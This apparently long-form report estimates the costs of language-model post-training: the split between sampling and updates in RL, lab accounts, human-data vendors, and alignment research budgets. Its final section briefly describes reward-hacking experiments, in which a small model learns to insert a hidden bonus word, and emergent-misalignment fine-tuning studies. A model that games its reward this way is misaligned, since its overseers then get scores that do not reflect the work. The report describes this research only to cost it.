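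These hours are not equivalent to H100-hours, because each AMD processor contains two units that the researchers count as separate GPUs drawing 200 watts each. If three units count as one H100, based on power alone, the total is about 1.6 million H100-hours, more than all the reinforcement learning. By the study's emissions estimates, data generation used slightly more energy than all the final training runs combined, including pretraining.

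### The same stages on a small budget

Few groups can spend on this scale. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller project, which taught two existing Qwen3 models to reason and answer in Cantonese. One model has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 30 billion but uses about 3 billion for each token. The team trained them mostly on a shared university cluster.

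SFT and DPO for both models took 283 GPU-hours, or about $570 at $2 an hour. The successful RLVR runs took 1,697 GPU-hours (about $3,400), and three failed attempts added 775, bringing the RLVR total to 2,472 (about $4,900). An appendix compares the 1,697 hours with 327 for all the earlier training, including some continued pretraining. The stage figures don't support that total, because continued pretraining took 302 hours on Google's TPUs rather than GPUs. The 327 hours match SFT and DPO plus the 44 hours of the first RLVR stage. Whether the comparison uses 283 or 327 hours, the successful RLVR runs cost five or six times as much as the other stages the team ran on GPUs.

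RLVR had two stages, and sampling took up a very different share of each. In the first, the models solved primary-school arithmetic problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The second covered six kinds of task, including code and science questions, and raised the limit to 16,384 tokens.

| | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, GPU-hours | 11 | 33 |
| Sampling's share of time | 37% | 23% |
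| Gradient updates' share of time | 22% | 41% |
| Second stage, GPU-hours | 430 | 1,223 |
| Sampling's share of time | 81% | 87% |

In the short stage, the 30B model spent more time on updates than on sampling. Another 28% of its time went to computing the probabilities of tokens it had already written, which the update also needs. Sampling took less than a quarter of the time, even though this was reinforcement learning. In the second stage, rollouts became longer and sampling took more time than updates. The 30B model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some ran to the length limit and took up most of the time. Sampling took 770 of the 889 seconds in a typical step.

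The same GPUs alternated between sampling and updates, so these shares of time are also approximate shares of cost. Across the stages combined, sampling took about 84% of the successful RLVR runs' GPU-hours. The short stage had a different balance, but it barely changes the combined share because the long stage accounts for most of the GPU-hours.

To reduce that bill, the team generated about 97,000 rollouts on 13,225 candidate problems before training. The larger model never solved 28% of the problems and always solved 18%. Dropping these uninformative problems cut the cost of rollouts by 46%. The team could not afford a separate test for the 8B model, so it relied on the larger model's results.

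Failures made up 31% of the RLVR hours, far below the 92% that Ai2 spent on development. The difference reflects Cheng and colleagues' budget as much as their efficiency. They ran each successful post-training stage once per model and could not compare settings. Their final 30B model scored 73.16 on a benchmark of Cantonese and general knowledge, up from 64.17 before RLVR, but the experiment can't show how much of that gain depended on the settings.

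The failed attempts also show that reward alone is a poor guide to whether a run is working. In the first, the 30B model reached a higher validation reward than in any later run, but the entropy of its outputs, a measure of their variety, fell by 82% and the gradient became unstable. The team then corrected for differences between its sampling and training software, but entropy still fell by 54% in the second attempt. The third ran out of memory after two steps. For the fourth, the team halved the learning rate and loosened a limit on how strongly updates could reinforce unlikely tokens, and the run finished.

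GPU-hours don't include one of the project's main inputs, labelling by another company's model. To build preference pairs, the team had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash score 243,400 answers for each of the two models. A sponsor, Votee AI, paid for the use of proprietary models. The team collected no human preference labels because it lacked the resources, and people wrote or checked the reasoning in only 131 training examples.

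Training on the pairs unintentionally made the models worse at following format instructions. The selection rule required the preferred answer to be longer than the rejected one and did not reward following the requested format. After DPO, only 10% of benchmark answers were a single letter, as the prompt required, down from 70%. The training curves looked successful, and the researchers found the problem only when they examined what the models wrote.

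### How much the share varies

In other measurements, sampling also usually takes half the time or more, but the figures vary. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, measured at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SortedRL*, put the share at up to 70% when answers can reach 16,000 tokens. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72% for two reasoning set-ups.

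Sampling tends to take a higher share in tasks where the model acts over many turns. *PEARL* (2026) reports 82% for an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, even though sampling had four times as many GPUs as updates. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports about 95% for a model completing household tasks in a text-based game.

| Measurement | Workload | Sampling's share of time |
|---|---|---|
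| Gholipour and colleagues | Answers typical of a deployed product | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | The same, with long reasoning | 58% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 1.5B model | At least 50% |
| *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* | Two reasoning set-ups | 65–72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% |
| *PEARL* | Software tasks, 8B model | 82% |
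| *Selective Rollout* | Text-based game, up to 30 turns | About 95% |

These shares are not strictly comparable. In tasks with tools, sampling time can include waiting for commands to finish. When sampling and updates run on separate GPUs, a share of elapsed time also differs from a share of the bill, as it did for Olmo 3. Comparing the same system under two workloads is more informative. Gholipour and colleagues saw the share rise from 49% to 58% when answers became longer. It rose much more between the two CantoneseLLM stages, although other settings also changed there.

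Sampling's share of training time also depends on the hardware. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model with sampling spread across 64 H200 GPUs. Updates took 104–115 seconds per step with every sampling method tested, so any time saved had to come from sampling. The paper notes that sampling would take a larger share of the time with fewer GPUs, or with a model too large for each GPU to run its own copy.

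Better engineering can reduce the share spent on sampling, but the stages it doesn't speed up soon limit the benefit. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. This made sampling 1.8 times as fast in one of the two reasoning set-ups, but the whole step only 1.4 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues reduced idle time. In their tests, 80% of answers finished within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% could run to the limit. Grouping answers of similar length for each update cut the idle share of sampling capacity from 74% to less than 6%.

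*psRL* (2026) challenges the focus on sampling. Some newer methods for training agents split a rollout into steps and make a training example from each step and everything before it. The model generates the text once, but the update may process the early steps many times. If a rollout has 20 steps of equal length, the 20 examples together contain 10.5 times as many tokens as the rollout. Unless the software reuses the shared text, updates can then cost more than sampling.

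The robot-control project *CaPtain* shows that reinforcement learning can be expensive even when sampling is not. Training its 4-billion-parameter model took 1,290 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 120 of SFT, a ratio similar to those in language projects. But updates took most of the reinforcement learning time. Each round had 1,269–1,507 sequences and lasted 14–18 minutes, and updates took about half a second per sequence, or 11–13 minutes per round.

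### DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M1

Two Chinese companies have published the total cost of successful training runs for much larger models, but neither separates the cost of sampling from the cost of updates.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. R1-Zero, a forerunner that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without SFT, took 101,000 of those hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The remaining 5,000 went into creating an SFT dataset of about 805,000 examples, at little more than a cent per example. Sampling a fixed dataset once therefore cost little compared with reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek also reused some examples from an earlier model.

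The total excludes pretraining and the trials that DeepSeek ran on older GPUs with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. It also omits the cost of the annotators who checked the reasoning in some of the SFT data for accuracy. The $294,000 therefore covers only the compute for the listed runs, once DeepSeek had a base model and a method it trusted.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a rental cost of $534,700 for three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. That works out to about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each. The model has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion per token. Its design reduces the compute needed for long outputs. MiniMax calculates that at 100,000 tokens the model needs about a quarter of the operations that DeepSeek-R1 does.

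MiniMax attributes some of the efficiency to a new training method. In a separate comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model, the method matched an established alternative with half as many training steps. The $534,700 figure excludes the cost of this comparison and of finding a numerical mismatch between the sampling and training software that had kept rewards from rising.

The reinforcement learning figure also leaves out a much larger expense. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax continued pretraining the model on 7.5 trillion tokens. At 6N operations per token and 30% utilisation, this would have taken about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or seven times as many as the reinforcement learning took. That training may have served other purposes too, but MiniMax presents it as preparation for the later stages. A group without a suitable base model could not reproduce M1 for half a million dollars.

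| Training | GPU-hours | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| *CaPtain*, reinforcement learning | 1,290 | $2,600 |
| CantoneseLLM v2, both models, RLVR | 1,697 | $3,400 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, final RLVR run | 95,900 | $192,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1 | 142,000 | $284,000 |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning | 258,000 | $535,000 |
| Olmo 3, all reinforcement learning with development | 1,413,000 | $2.8 million |

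Every figure except MiniMax's is calculated at $2 an hour. The costs vary widely, and model size explains only part of the variation. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models are far larger than Olmo 3, yet their published totals are lower than the cost of Ai2's full programme, because only Ai2 counted its development runs.

### What is missing from the public record

All of these projects released their models or built on open ones. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable breakdown for their leading models, and it is hard to predict how theirs would differ. Long tasks with many tool calls should raise the cost of sampling, while custom hardware and large engineering teams could lower it. Training on many overlapping examples from each rollout could shift costs towards updates. Olmo 3's 71% is therefore weak evidence about the share at a frontier company. Olmo 3's development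 share is better supported, since Denain and Wu reached a similar range from company finances.

The tasks are also unusually quick to score. In the first CantoneseLLM stage, calculating rewards for 150 steps took about 11 seconds. Most of the other measurements also come from mathematics, code or games, where a program can check the result, so they compare sampling with updates when labels cost almost nothing. MiniMax did include creative writing and other tasks that needed a model to judge the answers, but it reported only a single total, so the cost of judging can't be separated out.

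Labor costs are even harder to find in these accounts. DeepSeek does not report what its annotators cost, and Ai2's study covers GPUs, energy and water but not salaries.

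## What company accounts and the market for human data show

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts, which cover staff and suppliers as well as computers. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic filed for its own listing that October. Their documents don't give the cost of individual models, but their company-wide totals include the experiments and salaries that most reports on single training runs leave out.

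### The share of research compute in final runs

Denain and Wu used the two Hong Kong prospectuses to estimate what share of research and development (R&D) compute went into final runs. R&D compute is a company's spending on computing, excluding the cost of serving customers. They count both the pretraining and the post-training of a released model as part of its final run.

The analysis took twelve months of R&D compute spending from each prospectus and matched it with the models that the company released over a twelve-month period. The release period started one quarter later than the spending period because a company pays for compute well before it releases a model. The analysis then converted each model's operation count into money, using the GPU's peak speed, its utilisation and a price per GPU-hour.

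The researchers repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying utilisation, prices and some operation counts because these are uncertain. Each repetition applied the same GPU price to every model, so errors in the price could not cancel out across models.

The OpenAI figures rely on an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which drew on documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. According to these documents, OpenAI's 2024 costs included $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's portion of a bill that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion, and the final runs' share of it would fall from 9.6% to 8%.

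| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share in final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Development's share at these companies therefore ranges from 77% to 90%. Ai2's measured share for Olmo 3, 82%, is within that range.

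One or two models largely determine each estimate. Epoch AI believes OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000–100,000 GPUs for 90–165 days. That implies a cost of roughly $400 million, most of the $480 million in the table. At MiniMax, the video model Hailuo 02 could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. This estimate is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes MiniMax's spending on developing those models.

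The accounting data have problems too. Z.ai's prospectus counts only the R&D compute that the company bought from others, so the true share that went to final runs may be lower than 12.3%. A separate Epoch AI breakdown puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, so the twelve-month figure of $141 million looks too low, which would make the 22.6% share too high.

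Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, as does Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train on. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and the researchers think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

### Where human data could fit in the accounts

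In the industry, "human data" means anything people produce for training or testing a model, such as preference labels, example answers, practice tasks and grading criteria. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending has no category for it. Purchases from labelling companies presumably fall under "other", and wages for in-house annotators under "staff".

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
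|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Staff and other, per $1 of R&D compute | $0.71 | $0.94 | $0.66 |

The last row, calculated from the others, gives an upper limit on spending on human data. Even if MiniMax and Z.ai had employed only annotators and bought only labels, they would have spent less on human data than on R&D compute. They must have spent far less than this limit, because the same lines also include the cost of researchers, marketing and offices.

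The ceiling for Anthropic is less certain. Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections, and it counted the entire $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as compute. If that sum included purchased data, the ceiling would be too low.

Anthropic's IPO filing gives firmer totals for 2026. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). If the company had no other large use for compute, it spent about $6 billion of this on R&D.

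The filing's totals also put a rough ceiling on Anthropic's spending on human data. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion, of which $8 billion was not compute. Some of that $8 billion was equity compensation and similar items. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.62 billion without them. That leaves about $5.7 billion for salaries, marketing, human data and everything else. This ceiling is too close to spending on R&D compute to show how spending on human data compares with it.

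EconoTimes gives no separate amount for human data, contractors or safety research. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit purpose. This governance duty does not imply any particular budget. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the full text, that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

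Anthropic's compute spending has continued to rise quickly, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Part of the recent increase reflects higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes an amended filing in which Anthropic says that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. About half of the quarter's compute was short-term, so comparing spending in dollars makes compute look larger relative to human data than it would at long-term prices.

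### What the vendors earn

Since the accounts don't show what labs pay for human data, the next best evidence is the revenue of the companies that sell it. Scale AI was long one of the largest. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) quotes a Bloomberg report that Scale's revenue was about $870 million in 2024. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a study for SemiAnalysis, puts it above $1.4 billion for the same year. Meta has since absorbed most of Scale, and other labs largely stopped buying from it because they did not want Meta to see which data they needed.

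Surge AI and Mercor were among the companies that filled the gap. Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge's revenue was running at close to $1 billion a year in January 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document that the news site The Information obtained. These figures appear in a Chinese-language article by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

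| Vendor | Period | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Zhu and Kang |
| Scale AI | 2024 | Over $1.4 billion | Kourabi and Patel |
| Surge AI | Annual rate, January 2026 | Close to $1 billion | Kourabi and Patel |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | 茄子 |
| Mercor | Annual rate, June 2026 | $2 billion | 茄子 |

An annual rate multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is more than customers have paid in any past year, which is why Mercor's June rate is much more than twice its half-year revenue. The two estimates for Scale also differ by more than half a billion dollars, even though they cover a year that had already ended. Any total for the market contains errors of that size.

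### Prices of labels, expert time and environments

In early 2025, Lambert put the price of one human preference label at about $5–20 in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*. At those prices, 100,000 preference pairs would cost $500,000 to $2 million. The wide range is plausible because some comparisons take a few moments and others require checking a proof or reading a long document.

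An hour of expert time has no comparable public price, but Mercor's accounts show the markup. The company pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the lawyers, doctors and other specialists who do the work, so a lab pays roughly $150 for every $100 an expert receives. The markup has grown, with Mercor's gross margin rising from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

Experts also do more than choose between two answers. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to reward the model. Some also grade the model's attempts. Contracts usually last at least three months, so a lab that needs 50 examples from a specialist may have to commit to much more work than that.

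RL environments range from nearly free to very expensive. A copy of a shopping or food-delivery website, on which a model can practise placing orders, often costs about $20,000. OpenAI bought hundreds of them for ChatGPT Agent. At that price, they cost several million dollars in total, though they remain useful for training later models. In the earlier worked example, an 8-billion-parameter model sampled a 10,000-token answer for 0.6 cents, so one website copy costs as much as 3.3 million such rollouts. A frontier lab that trains several generations of models on a copy may spread its cost over enough rollouts to make the cost per rollout trivial, but a small research group would never run that many.

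For coding tasks, much of the human work already exists. SWE-rebench, a benchmark, started with about 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software projects. A language model wrote installation instructions for each suitable project. A program then checked that at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. This left 21,336 usable tasks without anyone paying people to label each one. Kourabi and Patel believe demand for such material is so strong that some buyers acquire failed start-ups to obtain their private code.

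### Three Llamas and a Tülu

Lambert also estimated what whole post-training projects had cost up to the end of 2024. Tülu 3 was his own team's project at Ai2, but his figures for Meta's models are guesses he made as an informed outsider.

| Model | Released | Estimated post-training cost | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Early 2023 | Far below $1 million | SFT only |
| Llama 2 | Mid-2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million preference pairs, RLHF, safety training |
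| Llama 3.1 | Mid-2024 | Over $50 million | Similar preference data, about 200 staff, larger models |
| Tülu 3 | Late 2024 | Over $1 million | No purchased human data |

At $5–20 each, 1.4 million preference pairs would cost $7–28 million, so human labels alone could account for most of the Llama 2 estimate. They can't explain the rise to $50 million for Llama 3.1, because Lambert assumes that Llama 3.1 used similar preference data. Staff alone could explain it, since 200 people at an assumed $250,000 a year would cost $50 million. A comparison of only human data and compute omits this expense.

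Lambert built these estimates mainly from headcount and data costs, and noted that compute would push them higher. They describe a period before long reinforcement-learning runs became normal. He thought post-training could account for 40% or more of total compute for reasoning models like OpenAI's o1. The split between spending on people and compute in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to the split two years later.

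### Does human data cost 3.1 times as much as compute?

Zhu and Kang argue that human data has become the largest marginal cost of training a frontier model. They compared the combined estimated 2024 revenue of labelling companies such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox with the combined compute cost of training six models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The labelling total was 3.1 times the compute total.

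The two totals cover very different amounts of activity. Vendors' revenue includes all the data that labs bought in a year, whether they used it in a released model, a failed experiment or a test. The compute total includes only six successful runs. Zhu and Kang acknowledge in a footnote that they exclude earlier research and the cost of building infrastructure, but their title makes a broader claim.

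The exclusion has a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $22–112 million, or roughly 0.4–2% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

Denain and Wu's results allow a fairer comparison. If final runs are a share *f* of R&D compute, dividing the compute total by *f* gives an estimate of all the R&D compute behind those runs. The ratio of human data to compute then becomes 3.1 × *f*.

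| Value of *f* | Human data per $1 of R&D compute | With the higher figure for Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | $0.30 | Up to $0.48 |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | $0.38 | Up to $0.61 |
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | $0.70 | Up to $1.13 |

In the middle column, human data costs less than compute in all three rows. It would cost more only if final runs took over 32% of R&D compute, well above the estimates for these companies. The right-hand column uses $1.4 billion in place of Scale's $870 million and is based on the generous assumption that Scale accounted for the whole market. Even then, human data costs more than compute only with MiniMax's share, which is probably too high.

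Comparing dollar amounts leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that in 2024 Scale earned $1.4 billion, Surge was already earning the $1 billion a year it reached by January 2026, and Mercor earned $100 million. Their combined revenue from all customers would be $2.5 billion, half of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. Including the other five developers' compute spending would lower the ratio further.

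But R&D compute may be too broad a comparison for post-training, because it also includes pretraining and experiments that need no human labels. At Ai2, post-training took 21% of all GPU-hours for Olmo 3. If the same was true of frontier labs in 2024, the 30 cents in the table's first row becomes about $1.40 of human data per dollar of post-training compute. Zhu and Kang's conclusion could then be correct, although the ratio would be smaller than theirs.

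Their growth figures deserve more caution. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while compute costs rose 1.3-fold, and they attribute most of the increase to Mercor, whose annual revenue rate rose from $1 million to $100 million. That growth adds only $99 million to a market in which Scale alone earned at least $870 million. The market's total could have risen 88-fold only if Scale had earned almost nothing the year before. The 88-fold figure is more likely an average of individual companies' growth rates, which gives a tiny vendor the same weight as a huge one.

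### The two case studies at $100 per example

To support the market-wide comparison, Zhu and Kang examined two models with published training costs. MiniMax used about 140,000 examples for M1's reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 each, these would have cost $14 million, about 28 times the roughly $500,000 spent on compute. SkyRL-SQL was trained to write database queries on about 600 examples. At the same price, these would have cost $60,000, or 167 times the $360 spent on compute.

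At Mercor's markup, $100 buys about 40 minutes from an expert who earns $100 an hour, which is a reasonable amount of time to write and check a difficult problem. Zhu and Kang add that human data would still be the larger cost if the price were ten times lower. The break-even prices support this claim. They are about $3.80 per example for M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL, both less than even Lambert's cheapest preference label.

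However, this test covers only errors in the price, and doesn't establish that anyone paid people to write the examples. MiniMax gave no labelling costs, and Zhu and Kang describe $100 as the price if a human, rather than another model, had done the work. SWE-rebench shows that a developer can also collect thousands of checkable tasks from existing human work. For examples that come from models or public sources, the relevant costs are sampling, filtering and engineers' time.

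The M1 comparison again counts the cost of all the data but only part of the compute. If MiniMax needed as much development compute for each final-run GPU-hour as Ai2 did for reinforcement learning, the total compute cost would be about 12 times that of the final run, or $6.4 million. Expert-written examples at $100 each would still cost about twice that total, but only a tenth as much as MiniMax's R&D compute for the year.

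SkyRL-SQL provides better evidence about small projects. When a run costs a few hundred dollars, even a modest set of new expert examples is the main expense, and it would still be with twelve times as much compute. A frontier lab can use the same examples across many experiments and several models, so it spends much more on compute per example. The ratio of spending on human data to spending on compute therefore depends heavily on the size of the project.

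### Why revenue is a poor measure of labelling

Vendors sell to many customers besides the developers of the six models. Kourabi and Patel say that Google, which developed none of the six, is one of the main buyers of human data. They also think Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. About 9% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers other than developers of foundation models, and its fundraising documents name Citi and the investment firm Blue Owl as clients. This part of the business is likely to grow. Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million investment in November 2026 and said that large companies were adopting services Mercor had built for the labs (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor expects foundation-model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

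Customers also buy more than labels. Mercor sells evaluation, in which experts test a finished model and the results need not be used for training. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds RL environments, in July 2026. Part of Mercor's future revenue will therefore pay for software engineering. A lab might reasonably count all of this as human data, but the total is not the cost of labelling training examples.

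The whole invoice is a cost to the lab, but estimating how much human judgement the money buys means subtracting the vendor's margin, which leaves about $410 million of Mercor's $614 million. Adding vendors' revenues together can also count some work twice, because when one company hires its experts through another, both record the same payment as revenue.

Other parts of the cost never reach a vendor. OpenAI was building its own human data team by January 2026 to avoid vendors' margins, and it runs an internal platform, Feather, for contractors. xAI has hired "AI tutors" directly since its early days. Google can study how people use its office software without buying copies of it from an environment company. Researchers who write grading instructions or read rollouts appear in the accounts as staff. These researchers probably do some of the most careful human oversight, so vendors' revenue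 could rise or fall without any change in that oversight.

Prices may not reflect the full cost of the work either. Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and buys from more than a dozen of them. Kourabi and Patel suggest that Anthropic wants many competing suppliers, partly because investors then subsidise the price. If investors do subsidise it, the suppliers' revenue understates what the work costs to produce, and prices could rise when the investment runs out.

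### The split at a frontier lab

A current estimate is most feasible for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, because its compute bill is public. Mercor earned $614 million over those six months, and Surge would have earned about $500 million at the rate reported for January. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue of about $1.1 billion is unknown. The table therefore covers three cases, in which Anthropic spent the equivalent of a tenth, a third or all of that sum on human data from any source, including its own annotators.

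| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | $110 million | $370 million | $1.1 billion |
| R&D compute | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Post-training's share of R&D compute | 40% | 21% | 5% |
| Human data per $1 of R&D compute | $0.02 | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Human data per $1 of post-training compute | $0.05 | $0.29 | About $5 |

The $4.5 billion is half of Anthropic's compute bill, the lowest amount that "most" of it could mean. The post-training shares are based on figures for other developers. The 40% is Lambert's figure for reasoning models, and the 21% is Ai2's. Kourabi and Patel report the 5% for Alibaba's Qwen, as a proportion of pretraining compute.

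Across these cases, human data costs between 2 and 25 cents per dollar of R&D compute. Even if Anthropic spent as much on human data as Mercor and Surge together received from all their customers, compute would still cost far more. Human data would cost more than compute only if there were an unreported in-house programme several times that size.

Estimates of the ratio of human data spending to post-training compute spending span a factor of about a hundred, and human data could be the larger cost. The high estimate is improbable for Anthropic because it combines the largest plausible data bill with the post-training share of a company that had barely begun to scale up reinforcement learning. If human data cost $370 million and R&D compute cost $6 billion, post-training compute would be the larger cost at any share of R&D compute above about 6%.

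Labs probably spend more on compute relative to human data now than in the period that Zhu and Kang studied. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, by You's estimate, and OpenAI's about threefold. Mercor's revenue grew more slowly, by 70% in a year, even though it presumably gained some of the business that Scale lost. A lab's spending on human data can therefore rise every year while shrinking as a share of its budget.

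## What alignment studies cost and who can afford them

Anthropic spends billions of dollars a year on compute, yet many alignment papers report costs of only a few thousand dollars. Researchers usually give these costs in GPU-hours, which are again converted here at $2 per hour. That rate is probably too high for older A100s and too low for newer H200s.

### Experiments on small models

For less than a dollar, researchers can reproduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to write short passages that met stated requirements, such as five sentences with no commas. The reward included a hidden bonus for using a word the prompt never mentioned, such as "silver". The model usually learned to insert the word within 100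 training steps.

A training run took about 30 minutes and cost $0.64, so the researchers could afford to vary the conditions many times. In one test, a word that appeared in only 0.16% of the model's early stories appeared in 48% of them by the end. Among five versions of the main task, hacking increased fastest in the one where the model could make almost no progress without it. Prime Intellect sells training services, so it has an interest in showing that such runs are cheap. The $0.64 also doesn't include pay for the staff who designed the task.

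Fine-tuning a small model to show a fault is also cheap. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested ways to prevent this during training. Excluding preliminary work, the experiments took about 1,000 GPU-hours on single A100 or A40 cards, costing at most about $2,000. The paper estimates that 100 fine-tuning runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 6,000 examples each, would take 80 GPU-hours, or $1.60 per run.

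Examining a larger misaligned model takes modest hardware too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of them misaligned. Most of the analyses used one to three A100s, and a researcher could run them more slowly on a single card by loading one model at a time. The exception was comparing gradients, which required storing about 17 trillion numbers. Memory was the constraint there, since a modern GPU at full speed could do the arithmetic in a fraction of a second.

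Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents, often by training small auxiliary networks that break it into features people can name. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports 500 A100-hours for this kind of work and another 100 for preliminary experiments, about $1,200 in total. *fmxcoders* (2026), a study of features that span several layers, took about 1,500 H100-hours, or $3,000. A single run took 12 hours for GPT-2, a small, old model, and 42 hours for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

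*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists its compute in more detail than most papers. The main training runs and sweeps took 665–790 H200-hours and evaluation took about 230, at a combined cost of roughly $1,800–2,000. The researchers also asked Claude for 50,000–80,000 judgements. At an assumed one cent each, these would cost $500–800, so AI labels could account for a fifth to a third of total spending, even in a field that seems to need little labelling.

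Researchers can run some studies without buying or renting GPUs. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulated communities of AI agents to see how the agents' values affect group behaviour. Its 312 simulations used 1.32 billion tokens through a commercial API. The paper prints the total cost as "$37,37", but at GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, its token counts come to $3,737, or about $12 per simulation.

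These totals omit salaries, which are probably the largest expense at this scale. Twelve weeks of full-time work at only $20 an hour costs $9,600, nearly five times the GPU bill for the study of fine-tuning defences. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour for their 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. At that rate, twelve weeks would cost $72,000.

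### Studies that pay for human judgement

Oversight research often needs people to judge model outputs, so its cost depends on how many judges it uses, how expert they are and how long they work. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether arguments between AI models help people assess claims about COVID-19. It lists $1,480 in pay and $493 in platform fees for 650 valid responses. That is about $3 per response, so the total may cover little more than screening. The researchers shortlisted 158 judges and later chose 51 people for the debates.

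Longer sessions cost more. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) budgets for a proposed study in which 750 people would each join an hour-long discussion. Paying participants $12–15 an hour would cost $9,000–11,250, human facilitators would add $2,000–3,000, and the language models would add just $200–400. Halving the price of AI would save only $100–200 of the $11,000–15,000 total.

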